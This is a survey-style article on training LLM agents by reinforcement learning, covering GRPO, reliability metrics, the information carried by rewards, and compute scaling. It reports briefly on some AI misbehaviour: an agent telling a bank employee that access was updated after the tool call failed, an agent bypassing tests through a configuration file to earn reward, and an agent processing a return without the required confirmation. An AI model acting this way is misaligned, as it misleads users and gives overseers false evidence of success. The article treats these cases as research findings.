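# Data efficiency and real-world reliability of reinforcement-learned agents: from academic benchmarks to production systems

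## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning, tested and put to work

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers developed the method on games, robots and industrial control. Developers of large language models now apply it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus.

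In the simplest case of reinforcement learning, a language model writes one response to one prompt and receives one score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat this as a single-step decision problem and contrast it with training agents, which involves many steps. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool can be a database query, a web search or a computer command, and the model calls it by writing its name and arguments. Some calls only fetch information, while others change something. The agent never sees the full state of the world it is changing, only what the tools return and what the user says.

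### One booking, from request to reward

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks for Thinkingbox, a test environment that simulates office work in five kinds of business. In one task, a guest with an upcoming booking writes to a fictional hotel chain's support agent and asks for a quiet room. They printed one successful run of this task almost in full in *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

The task has five parts: a starting database, the guest's goal, a set of tools, a simulated guest and a list of hidden checks. The hotel chain's database has 17 tables. The agent has 38 tools, ten of which can change records, and an operating manual of about 3,700 words. A second language model plays the guest and gives facts such as the booking reference only if the agent asks.

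In the printed run, the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, searched the manual and told the guest that a quiet room costs nothing extra but that the hotel cannot guarantee one. It asked for the booking reference and email address, then used them to look up the booking, the guest's profile and any support tickets. It found a ticket already open about the same request. It wrote "quiet room" into the booking's special requests, updated the open ticket and marked it solved. One complete try like this, from the first instruction to the final state, is an attempt, which papers also call an episode, trial or rollout.

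A verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a database check, a trained model or a person. Here it is a program that compares the final database with the one correct final state specified by the task's writers. The agent may search in any order and ask extra questions, but every check has to pass. The attempt fails if an update is missing or if the agent makes an extra one, such as creating a duplicate ticket or changing somebody else's booking. The result becomes the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. This run received a reward of 1. Any failed check would have made it 0, with no partial credit and no reward for intermediate steps. Researchers call training with rewards from an automatic check of the outcome reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

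The model only produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model that handles its instructions, tools, memory, retries and permissions. In Thinkingbox, for instance, the harness ends the conversation when the agent writes a completion marker, and it allows the guest at most ten follow-up messages. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as central to what an agent can do, since it determines what the model observes and how the agent recovers from failures.

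### From rewards to a changed model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. Midway through the booking conversation, the policy gives some probability to asking for the email address and some to every other continuation, and training shifts those probabilities. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion begins. It may have been trained only to predict text, or it may already have gone through several other rounds of training.

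The choice of base model matters a good deal, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model happens to produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a deliberately trivial task, reproducing a film quotation word for word. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for about forty training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The obstacle was the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues report that, with partial credit for near misses, models can learn behaviour that they almost never showed at the start.

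A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was for the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, handles this by comparing attempts at the same task with each other. The model makes a group of G attempts, the verifier scores them all, and each attempt receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

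Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose the agent tries the booking task eight times and succeeds three times. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or a piece of one) that the model generated in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those it generated in the failed attempts. A cap on the size of each update, and often a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the policy from changing too abruptly. An older method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

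This scheme assigns credit crudely, giving the polite opening sentence and the decisive change to the booking the same advantage. Only comparison over many attempts can show which steps mattered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all the attempts had the same outcome. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of about +2.65, twice the figure above, while a group with eight identical rewards provides no training signal.

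The group average is harder to define when the training software receives one attempt as several pieces, which happens when a harness summarises a long conversation or hands part of the job to a second agent. He and colleagues found that only 36% of attempts in their coding runs stayed in one piece. If a successful attempt is split into three pieces and a failed one stays whole, the average reward is 1/2 when counted by attempt but 3/4 when counted by piece. They argue for counting by attempt, since the way a harness splits an attempt should not change what the agent learns from the group. Existing training software uses both methods.

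### What the test scores mean

Testing runs the same loop without the final step, so the policy stays as it is. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed. Two other measures need repeated attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed for customer-service agents, is the share of tasks solved on every one of k attempts. If a task has c successes in n attempts, the estimates for that task are

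$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the tester averages them over all tasks. Take a task with 15 successes in 20 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.75, its pass@2 about 0.95 and its pass^2 about 0.55. Pass@k suits work in which somebody can pick out the good attempt and throw away the others, as with code that comes with tests. A hotel guest gets one attempt, and the next guest gets another, so the hotel has more reason to look at pass^k.

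All these figures depend on the verifier being right. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct attempts it fails. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of error in the isolated environments ("sandboxes") they run at Amazon to train coding agents. Their tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real software issues, each with a reference patch that fixes the problem. Of 500 reference patches, 15 received verdicts that changed with the execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access. An empty patch passed on two tasks. An earlier agent had also used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well with the verifier without doing the intended task.

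### Four settings

Results about such agents come from four rather different places, and a number from one of them often travels to another without its circumstances.

| Setting | Model | Tasks | Harness | Verifier | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model | Open model, often under 10 billion parameters | Problems with known answers, or a few thousand coding tasks | Often minimal | Exact match or tests | A wasted experiment |
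| Frontier training run | A developer's strongest model, or specialists that feed into it | Many domains at once | The developer's own, built for volume | Mostly automatic, at very large scale | A wrong lesson that training repeats |
| Benchmark | Any finished model, left unchanged | A fixed set, often a few hundred | The tester's, the same for every model | One fixed set of checks per task | A lower score |
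| Production system | Usually an off-the-shelf model | Whatever users bring | The full product, with permissions and approvals | Mostly people | Harm to a user or a business |

Small models let researchers run experiments that would be too expensive to run systematically at full scale. Clay and colleagues, for example, could train a model beforehand to make the film quotation more or less likely, then observe how reinforcement learning affected it. In work closer to practice, He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 coding examples, using the kind of harness that agents use in deployment, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

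*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a frontier run that trained separate expert models for different domains and then merged more than ten of them into one. To merge them, a student model was trained to match the experts' output probabilities on text the student itself had generated. DeepSeek's platform manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Smaller models are also trained at this sort of scale. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of a mid-sized model, with 35 billion parameters, on coding tasks. In each attempt, the agent edits code in one sandbox, and the trainer extracts the patch and applies it in a fresh one, where tests produce the GRPO reward.

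Benchmarks keep nearly all conditions the same so that models can be compared. The coding evaluation in *DeepSeek-V4* gives the model a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. Thinkingbox gives every model the same manual, tools and simulated guest, which always cooperates, never misremembers a date and never changes its mind. Li and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one defensible resolution, because their check needs a single correct final state. Real guests and requests differ in all these ways. Distribution shift is the general name for such a difference between the cases an agent or verifier was built or tested on and those it meets in use.

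A production system is an agent doing work for real users, with real consequences. The best evidence on how companies build these systems is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 in-depth interviews with a survey of 306 practitioners and found that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises that study's figures: 68% of the agents run at most ten steps before a person has to step in, 70% rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model without further training, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The answers date from 2025, so the ten-step figure in particular may be out of date. If the 70% figure is still roughly right, reinforcement learning reaches most production systems only indirectly, through a model whose developer trained it on other tasks and probably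 in another harness.

In one failed attempt on the Thinkingbox benchmark, an employee of a fictional bank asked for a higher level of access to an internal application. The agent's tool call returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access. In the benchmark, this is one failure among the 10,140 attempts that each model makes. At a real bank, the employee would have wrongly believed that the access had been updated, and no support ticket would have recorded the request.

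### Learning speed, score and dependability

Discussions of these agents often conflate how fast an agent learns, how well it scores and how dependable it is in use. Learning speed is how much the policy improves during training for each attempt or each hour of computing. A score measures one version of the model on one set of tasks. Dependability is whether the agent succeeds repeatedly with the users and systems it actually encounters, and how bad its failures are.

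Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks, none of them in the benchmark, and its pass@1 score rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Measuring how quickly it learned requires counting attempts as well. The run scheduled 18 groups of eight attempts for each update and produced its best model at checkpoint 50, after about 7,200 attempts if one checkpoint is one update. Even with that count, a fast rise can mean that the base model was already close to succeeding, as it was in Clay and colleagues' experiments when they had taught the model the quotation in advance.

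Neither figure is enough to judge whether an agent is dependable. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 has a higher pass@1 than GPT-6 Astra, 65% against 58%, yet Astra solved 231 tasks on all twenty attempts and GPT-5.4 only 128. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench, which has airline and retail tasks similar to the hotel booking, partly because errors can build up over a long conversation and repeated runs expose this. But a check limited to the database can miss errors. On 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the verifier does not check the agent's final message to the user, so an agent could change the booking correctly, describe the change wrongly and still earn a 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in τ-bench, where an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still receive full reward.

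## How much an agent learns from each attempt

Li and colleagues trained a model on office tasks for about 7,200 attempts, which raised its score by nine points. The only feedback on each attempt was a pass or a fail, so the feedback from the whole run fits into about 900 bytes, roughly the size of a long paragraph. How much a model can learn from so little feedback depends a good deal on what it could already do.

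### The most that a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A success at p = 0.01 is very informative (6.6 bits), but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and the 99 failures were almost certain anyway. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that nearly always succeeds learns as little per attempt as one that nearly always fails. It also counts only the reward. An attempt is full of other information, such as error messages and search results, but training on outcomes makes no direct use of it.

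GRPO wastes part of even this small amount, since groups with identical rewards teach the model nothing. If the G attempts in a group are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. The useful share of groups is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate p | Bits per attempt, at most | Useful share of groups of eight | Attempts per useful group |
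|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups are of limited help when successes are rare. At p = 0.01, 47% of groups of 64 are useful, but a success still takes a hundred attempts on average, whatever the group size. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Mixed Groups* that with groups of eight, at least half the groups are useful for any p between 0.08 and 0.92. The waste therefore comes from tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

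An agent's average score does not show how many tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B eight times on each of 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model failed every attempt on 25 tasks, passed every attempt on 14 and had mixed results on 61. If all the tasks had been equally hard, mixed results on 61 would imply a success rate of about 0.11 or 0.89, and the other 39 would have been either nearly all complete failures or nearly all complete successes. So the tasks must have differed widely in difficulty. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50% but no mixed results to learn from.

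The waste can be much larger. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to call tools, and only about 20% of the tasks gave any learning signal. For the smaller model, this was after they had removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

### The price of a bit in a long attempt

In supervised training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and is corrected on every one. Toby Ord compared this with outcome rewards in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 provides at most about 16 bits of information, or about 3 bits by Ord's estimate once a model predicts text fairly well. The outcome reward for a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens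 provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that agent tasks take a million output tokens per attempt, which would mean less than one millionth of a bit per token. These are rough estimates because developers rarely publish attempt lengths, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for outcome rewards to provide as much information per token as supervised training.

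In his 2025 essay *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that each attempt at a hard task also carries less information. If a model gets a question with a one-token answer right 1% of the time, showing it the correct answer supplies −log₂(0.01), or 6.6 bits, while telling it only whether its guess was right supplies 0.08. At a success rate of 90%, the correct answer supplies 0.15 bits and the right-or-wrong signal supplies 0.47. Patel argues that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model that starts at one in 100,000 would spend most of its training at low success rates, where outcome rewards carry almost no information.

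Longer tasks make this worse because they are usually also harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single wrong step makes the attempt fail. A ten-step task then has a success rate of about 0.60 and yields 0.97 bits per attempt, or about 10 steps per bit. A fifty-step task has a success rate of about 0.08 and yields 0.39 bits per attempt, or about 128 steps per bit. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which reduces the effect.

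Steps are also slow to produce because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, whereas supervised training can process a whole existing text at once. A single ALFWorld task with eight attempts of up to 30 steps needs as many as 240 calls to the model, and generating attempts took about 95% of the training time in Zhai and Wang's runs. In Liu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, each attempt was a single response to a given point in a conversation, and updating the model could take three to five times as much computation as generating the responses. A method that needs fewer attempts therefore helps much more in training like Zhai and Wang's, where generating attempts takes most of the time.

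The bound also suggests that making a good agent dependable will be difficult. Ord notes that training towards success rates above 99% may require practice on tasks the agent already does well, where each result provides very little information.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Game-playing programs of the 2010s often started with no prior knowledge, so every bit of information had to come from play. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, even simple Atari games that a person can pick up in minutes took millions of hours of play. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played the equivalent of tens of thousands of years, mostly against itself. An equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%, where, by the arithmetic above, each win or loss provides the most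 information. Developers could also tolerate this inefficiency because simulated games are cheap to run. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that data efficiency often becomes the limiting factor only in a real environment.

A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, and *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested how little more it needs to learn. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter has 3 million parameters, so it should have enough capacity for all the information in the rewards, and it did reach the same peak performance as training all 8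 billion weights. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

The result is consistent with the argument but is only a weak test of it. Even at one bit per parameter, the adapter could hold nearly ten times the 320,000 bits, so the outcome would probably have been the same if each attempt had taught the model five bits.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model made three passes through the 7,500 school-level word problems in GSM8K, with four attempts per problem, or 90,000 attempts in total. Everything it learned from them had to fit into 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with an adapter of the same size reached 83%. The 76% may be too low, because the original model scored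 88.2% on the same test in another of the paper's evaluations. Across six mathematics tests, the original model averaged 40.3%, a version with 13 trained parameters 50.1% and a fully trained one 55.2%, so training 13 parameters was enough for about two thirds of the improvement.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This would also explain why Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems before. All of these experiments are on mathematics, so they are not evidence that 26 bytes would be enough to teach an agent a hotel's booking rules.

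*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives the general form of this reply. A reward depends directly on whether the task succeeded, while most corrections in supervised training concern wording that doesn't affect the result, so a few bits from a reward can be more useful than many bits from supervised training. As evidence, the essay says that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to copy its own successful attempts, even though copying gives a signal at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the technical note *sft v rl* (2025) points out, when a model learns from its own attempts after a checker has filtered them, each attempt again provides only about as much information as the checker's verdict.

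These essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Ord concedes that much of the text on the internet has little value for any given task, and Patel calls the bits from rewards few but valuable. The reply accepts that rewards cannot teach a model something far from what it already does, such as language from scratch. This is why developers add "mid-training", which is supervised training on material that resembles the agent's later work. Clay and colleagues' film quotation illustrates this limit on a small scale. With groups of eight, a starting rate of 3.5% would make about 25% of groups useful, while a rate of 0.5% would make only about 4% useful.

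They still differ in breadth. Ord hypothesizes that models trained this way will improve on the tasks their developers choose and improve less on others, as happened with DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Counting bits can't show whether this is right, because the answer depends on how a model uses them.

### Choosing tasks and skipping attempts

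One way to reduce the number of useless groups is to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. Dynamic sampling filters tasks after the agent has attempted them, throwing away groups with identical rewards and drawing new tasks until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting each task's difficulty beforehand, because dynamic sampling still uses compute on the attempts it discards. The figures in Duncun and colleagues' comparison imply that dynamic sampling used about 1.6 times as many attempts as plain GRPO on mathematics, and it raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.2%.

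Their own method also predicts, using counts of each task's passes and failures to estimate its success rate. After f failures and no successes the estimate is 1/(2(f+1)), which is 0.056 after eight failures and 0.029 after sixteen, so the method can distinguish a task that has failed a few times from one that looks hopeless. It then favours tasks whose estimates resemble those of recent mixed groups. For questions that require web searches, it divides a task's priority by the number of tool calls the task usually needs. Average accuracy on mathematics reached 48.6%, with 29.6% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling. On questions that agents answered by searching a copy of Wikipedia, exact-match accuracy rose from 26.9% under plain GRPO to 30.6%, with 32.7% fewer tool calls than dynamic sampling. The gain over plain GRPO was mostly in accuracy, since the method used 14% more attempts on mathematics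 and 15% more tool calls on the Wikipedia questions.

Training on fewer tasks saves little time if the model makes just as many attempts. In *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 20% of a training set for variety and moderate difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this subset averaged 61.4% on five reasoning tests, compared with 61.7% for the full set and 56.3% for a random 20%. But it made as many attempts as with the full set, so training took 99% as long. When they also skipped the 60% of attempts that seemed least likely to help, based on each task's recent history, training took 57% as long as with the full set and accuracy was 61.1%. Skipping attempts at random gave 56.7%. Agent training sets are often small already (He and colleagues used 6,000 coding examples), so reducing the number of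 attempts is usually more useful than reducing the number of tasks.

Liu and colleagues use a simple rule for skipping tasks, leaving out any task on which every attempt passed in the last one or two rounds of training. This works because the agent usually keeps solving such tasks. For most of training, a task solved on every attempt in one round had a better than 80% chance of the same result in the next, and a better than 90% chance in multi-turn conversations. To reduce the computation needed for updates, Liu and colleagues also train on only some of the attempts in each group, choosing those whose rewards differ most.

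Unlike short answers, long agent attempts can be stopped partway. Zhai and Wang pause each group of eight attempts after ten steps and compare the actions so far. If the eight sequences are nearly identical, the software stops the group, because the attempts will probably all end the same way. On the 100 ALFWorld groups, this rule would have stopped 21, of which 17 were useless. Over four full training runs, it cut the total time by 10.7%. Success on unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, but with 50 test tasks this is little more than one extra task per run.

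Two results suggest caution about relying on filtering alone. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% when useless groups were removed from its updates, against 71.2% without filtering. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that dropping useless attempts did worse than a method that adapts how many attempts each task receives. Neither finding is surprising, because deleting a group after generating it saves nothing on generation, and the group would have contributed nothing to the update anyway.

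The most useful success rate may be below 50%. *ReNCE* (2026) reports clearly better results from training only on tasks where at least half the attempts fail than from training on every task with both successes and failures. The information bound gives no reason to prefer a success rate of 0.3 to one of 0.7, but a task at 0.3 has more room for improvement. ReNCE's training objective differs from GRPO's, so the benefit of choosing harder tasks may not carry over.

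### Partial credit and old attempts

A reward with more than two values can carry more information. If a booking task has ten checks and the reward is the share that pass, the eleven possible scores can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Perhaps more usefully, eight failed attempts will often have different scores, so the agent can learn from the group before it has ever succeeded. This is how partial credit helped in Clay and colleagues' experiments. With a reward at every token, the limit could grow with the length of the attempt, so *sft v rl* treats the one-bit limit as a design choice.

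Deciding what deserves credit is the hard part, because an agent could collect points for looking up the guest's booking and never change it. Patel cites DeepSeek's experience as a sign that useful intermediate rewards are hard to design for language models, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) instead used written critiques of earlier failures, and reports that training converged in under half the steps. The paper attributes the faster convergence to critiques carrying far more information than a single number, but it assumes this rather than measuring it in bits.

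An agent can learn more from each attempt by reusing it. This worked in Atari, where agents kept a large store of past play and learned from it repeatedly, whatever version of the policy had produced it. It works poorly for language models, whose training can become unstable even from slight numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that an untrained game agent benefits from any update in roughly the right direction, while a language model is already so finely adjusted that a slightly wrong update damages it.

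In principle, a trainer can correct for an attempt's age by weighting it according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the old policy was. Over long attempts, these weights can become extreme. If each of 10,000 tokens is just 0.1% more likely, the whole attempt is about 22,000 times more likely. Capping the weights keeps training stable but brings back some of the error they were meant to remove. Duncun and colleagues list several newer methods that reuse selected old groups. Tang and colleagues use "replay" differently, to mean returning to neglected tasks and having the current model attempt them afresh.

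### Difficulty depends on the token limit

A task's success rate also depends on how much the model may write before the software cuts it off. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this as a ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{token limit}}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where T is the number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. If that takes 4,000 tokens on average, a limit of 2,000 gives ξ = 0.5. The theory distinguishes three ranges. When ξ is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of attempts needed for reliable improvement grows without bound. Around 1, learning needs the fewest attempts. Far above 1, learning is stable, but each round adds less and needs more attempts, because the model already solves most tasks with room to spare.

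Tests on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters broadly agreed. Below about ξ = 0.8 there was almost no learning signal on mathematics problems, and the best range was about 1.5 to 2.0, or 6,000 to 8,000 tokens in the example. Wachi and colleagues then trained two of the models under different limits and saw accuracy rise sharply near ξ = 1 and level off beyond about 1.5. Failure to learn probably explains only part of the near-zero accuracy at tight limits, since a strict limit also cuts off answers the untrained model would have got right.

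The theory gives only rough guidance for agents, because it assumes that earlier solutions earn a larger reward and excludes tasks that the starting model cannot solve. Wachi and colleagues leave plain pass-or-fail rewards as an open problem. Still, an agent's step limit works much like a token limit, so a trainer who sees mostly failed groups may do better to raise the step limit than to look for easier tasks.

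### Learning during a run without changing the model

All the methods so far change a model's weights. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July 2026 study by ByteDance's research group Seed, uses "learning" to describe agents that improve by keeping their files, notes and earlier feedback, which changes the policy's input without changing the policy. The study covers roughly 38,000 hours of agent interaction on 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, office work and games. In the main experiment, five already trained models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each had three 12-hour runs on each task. They ran in the ready-made harnesses Codex and Claude Code, and the study reports no change to any model's weights.

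Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. The fit is extremely close (R² = 0.998), but some of the curve's smoothness comes from averaging and from using best-so-far scores, which can never fall. Individual tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, against 0.39 for this one.

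The study also found that "learning speed", the points gained in two hours on 18 selected tasks, doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. This is evidence that newer models make better use of feedback during a run, but it does not show how many attempts it takes to train them.

A better comparison ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, both with a 12-hour budget. One continuous run scored 43.0 points on average, while the best of six two-hour runs, with everything erased between them, scored 36.1. Lucky results from repeated tries therefore don't fully explain the continuous run's gain.

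The feedback in these runs was much more detailed than a pass or a fail. In one task, an agent submitted 224 versions of a reconstruction of the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. With a pass-or-fail reward, those submissions could have supplied at most 224 bits. Instead, the agent received a separate score for each part of the analysis. It saw that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weak point and raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour. The model's weights don't change during a run, so the next agent has to find the weak point again unless someone gives it the saved files and feedback or trains the model on them.

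## How training gains change with model size and computing power

Few developers can afford to try every training method at full scale. They compare methods in short runs or on small models, then use the best one for a long run on a large model. This works only if the methods rank the same at full scale, and sometimes the ranking reverses.

### The curve of a single run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying how gains grow with computing power. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems from training and, every 100 training steps, measured the model's average pass rate on them over 16 attempts each. In stable runs the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

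$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

C is the computing power used so far, here in GPU-hours, and R_C is the pass rate at that point. R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around C_mid. The EdgeBench curve for agents that learn from saved notes has the same form, but here training changes the model's weights.

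Predictions of a run's final performance depend a good deal on the formula used. Studies of pretraining usually fit a power law, so Khatri and colleagues tried one on the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, or 74% when they left out more of the early data. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% both times, and the run leveled off near 65%.

Two of their fitted curves show how a short comparison can mislead. A run that used 768 attempts for each update had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, an exponent of 1.92 and a ceiling of 61.0%. A run with 2,048 attempts per update had a midpoint of 10,909, an exponent of 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%. Suppose that both start from a pass rate of 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula then gives:

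| GPU-hours | 768 attempts per update | 2,048 attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of the study's first round of comparisons, the smaller batch leads by 17 points, but the larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours and finishes ahead. A starting rate between 20% and 40% would put the crossing between about 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Fitting a curve to each run is safer than comparing the latest scores, but the run has to be long enough for the curve to start flattening, and at 10,000 GPU-hours the larger batch has not reached the midpoint of its curve.

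The predictions extended to only two to three times the computing power used to fit them, always with the same model, data and method. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 100,000. For the larger Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

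The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stalled while the held-out pass rate was still rising. The curve also can't be used to predict when training will break down. A standard GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit. These results cover single responses to mathematics and some coding problems, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents that work over many turns to future research.

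### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a training recipe called ScaleRL. One group of processors continuously generates attempts while another updates the model, and the generators switch to the new model weights even in the middle of an attempt. The recipe interrupts overlong reasoning with a phrase telling the model to answer. Its loss function, CISPO, caps the weight given to attempts from an older version of the model. The recipe leaves groups of attempts with identical rewards out of the update and permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

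A few choices, tested one at a time, changed the ceiling a lot. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and replacing a common loss function (DAPO) with CISPO raised it considerably. Allowing responses of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5% but delayed the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Scout, the larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and exceeded the smaller model's best result using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

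Generating attempts without pause mostly saved time and had little effect on the performance ceiling. The rules for averaging the loss over attempts and for scaling advantages also had little effect on the ceiling. Dropping mastered problems is harder to classify. It raised the ceiling in its own test, but Khatri and colleagues list the choice of training problems among the factors that mainly affect speed.

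These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers started from the full recipe and undid one choice at a time, nearly every version ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling, including the version without the precision fix and the one without CISPO. The precision fix added nine points in a weak recipe and almost nothing in a strong one, though it helped again on Scout. When a small study reports that a technique raises the ceiling, the technique may therefore only be fixing a weakness in that study's baseline.

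### Dividing a budget between tasks, attempts and steps

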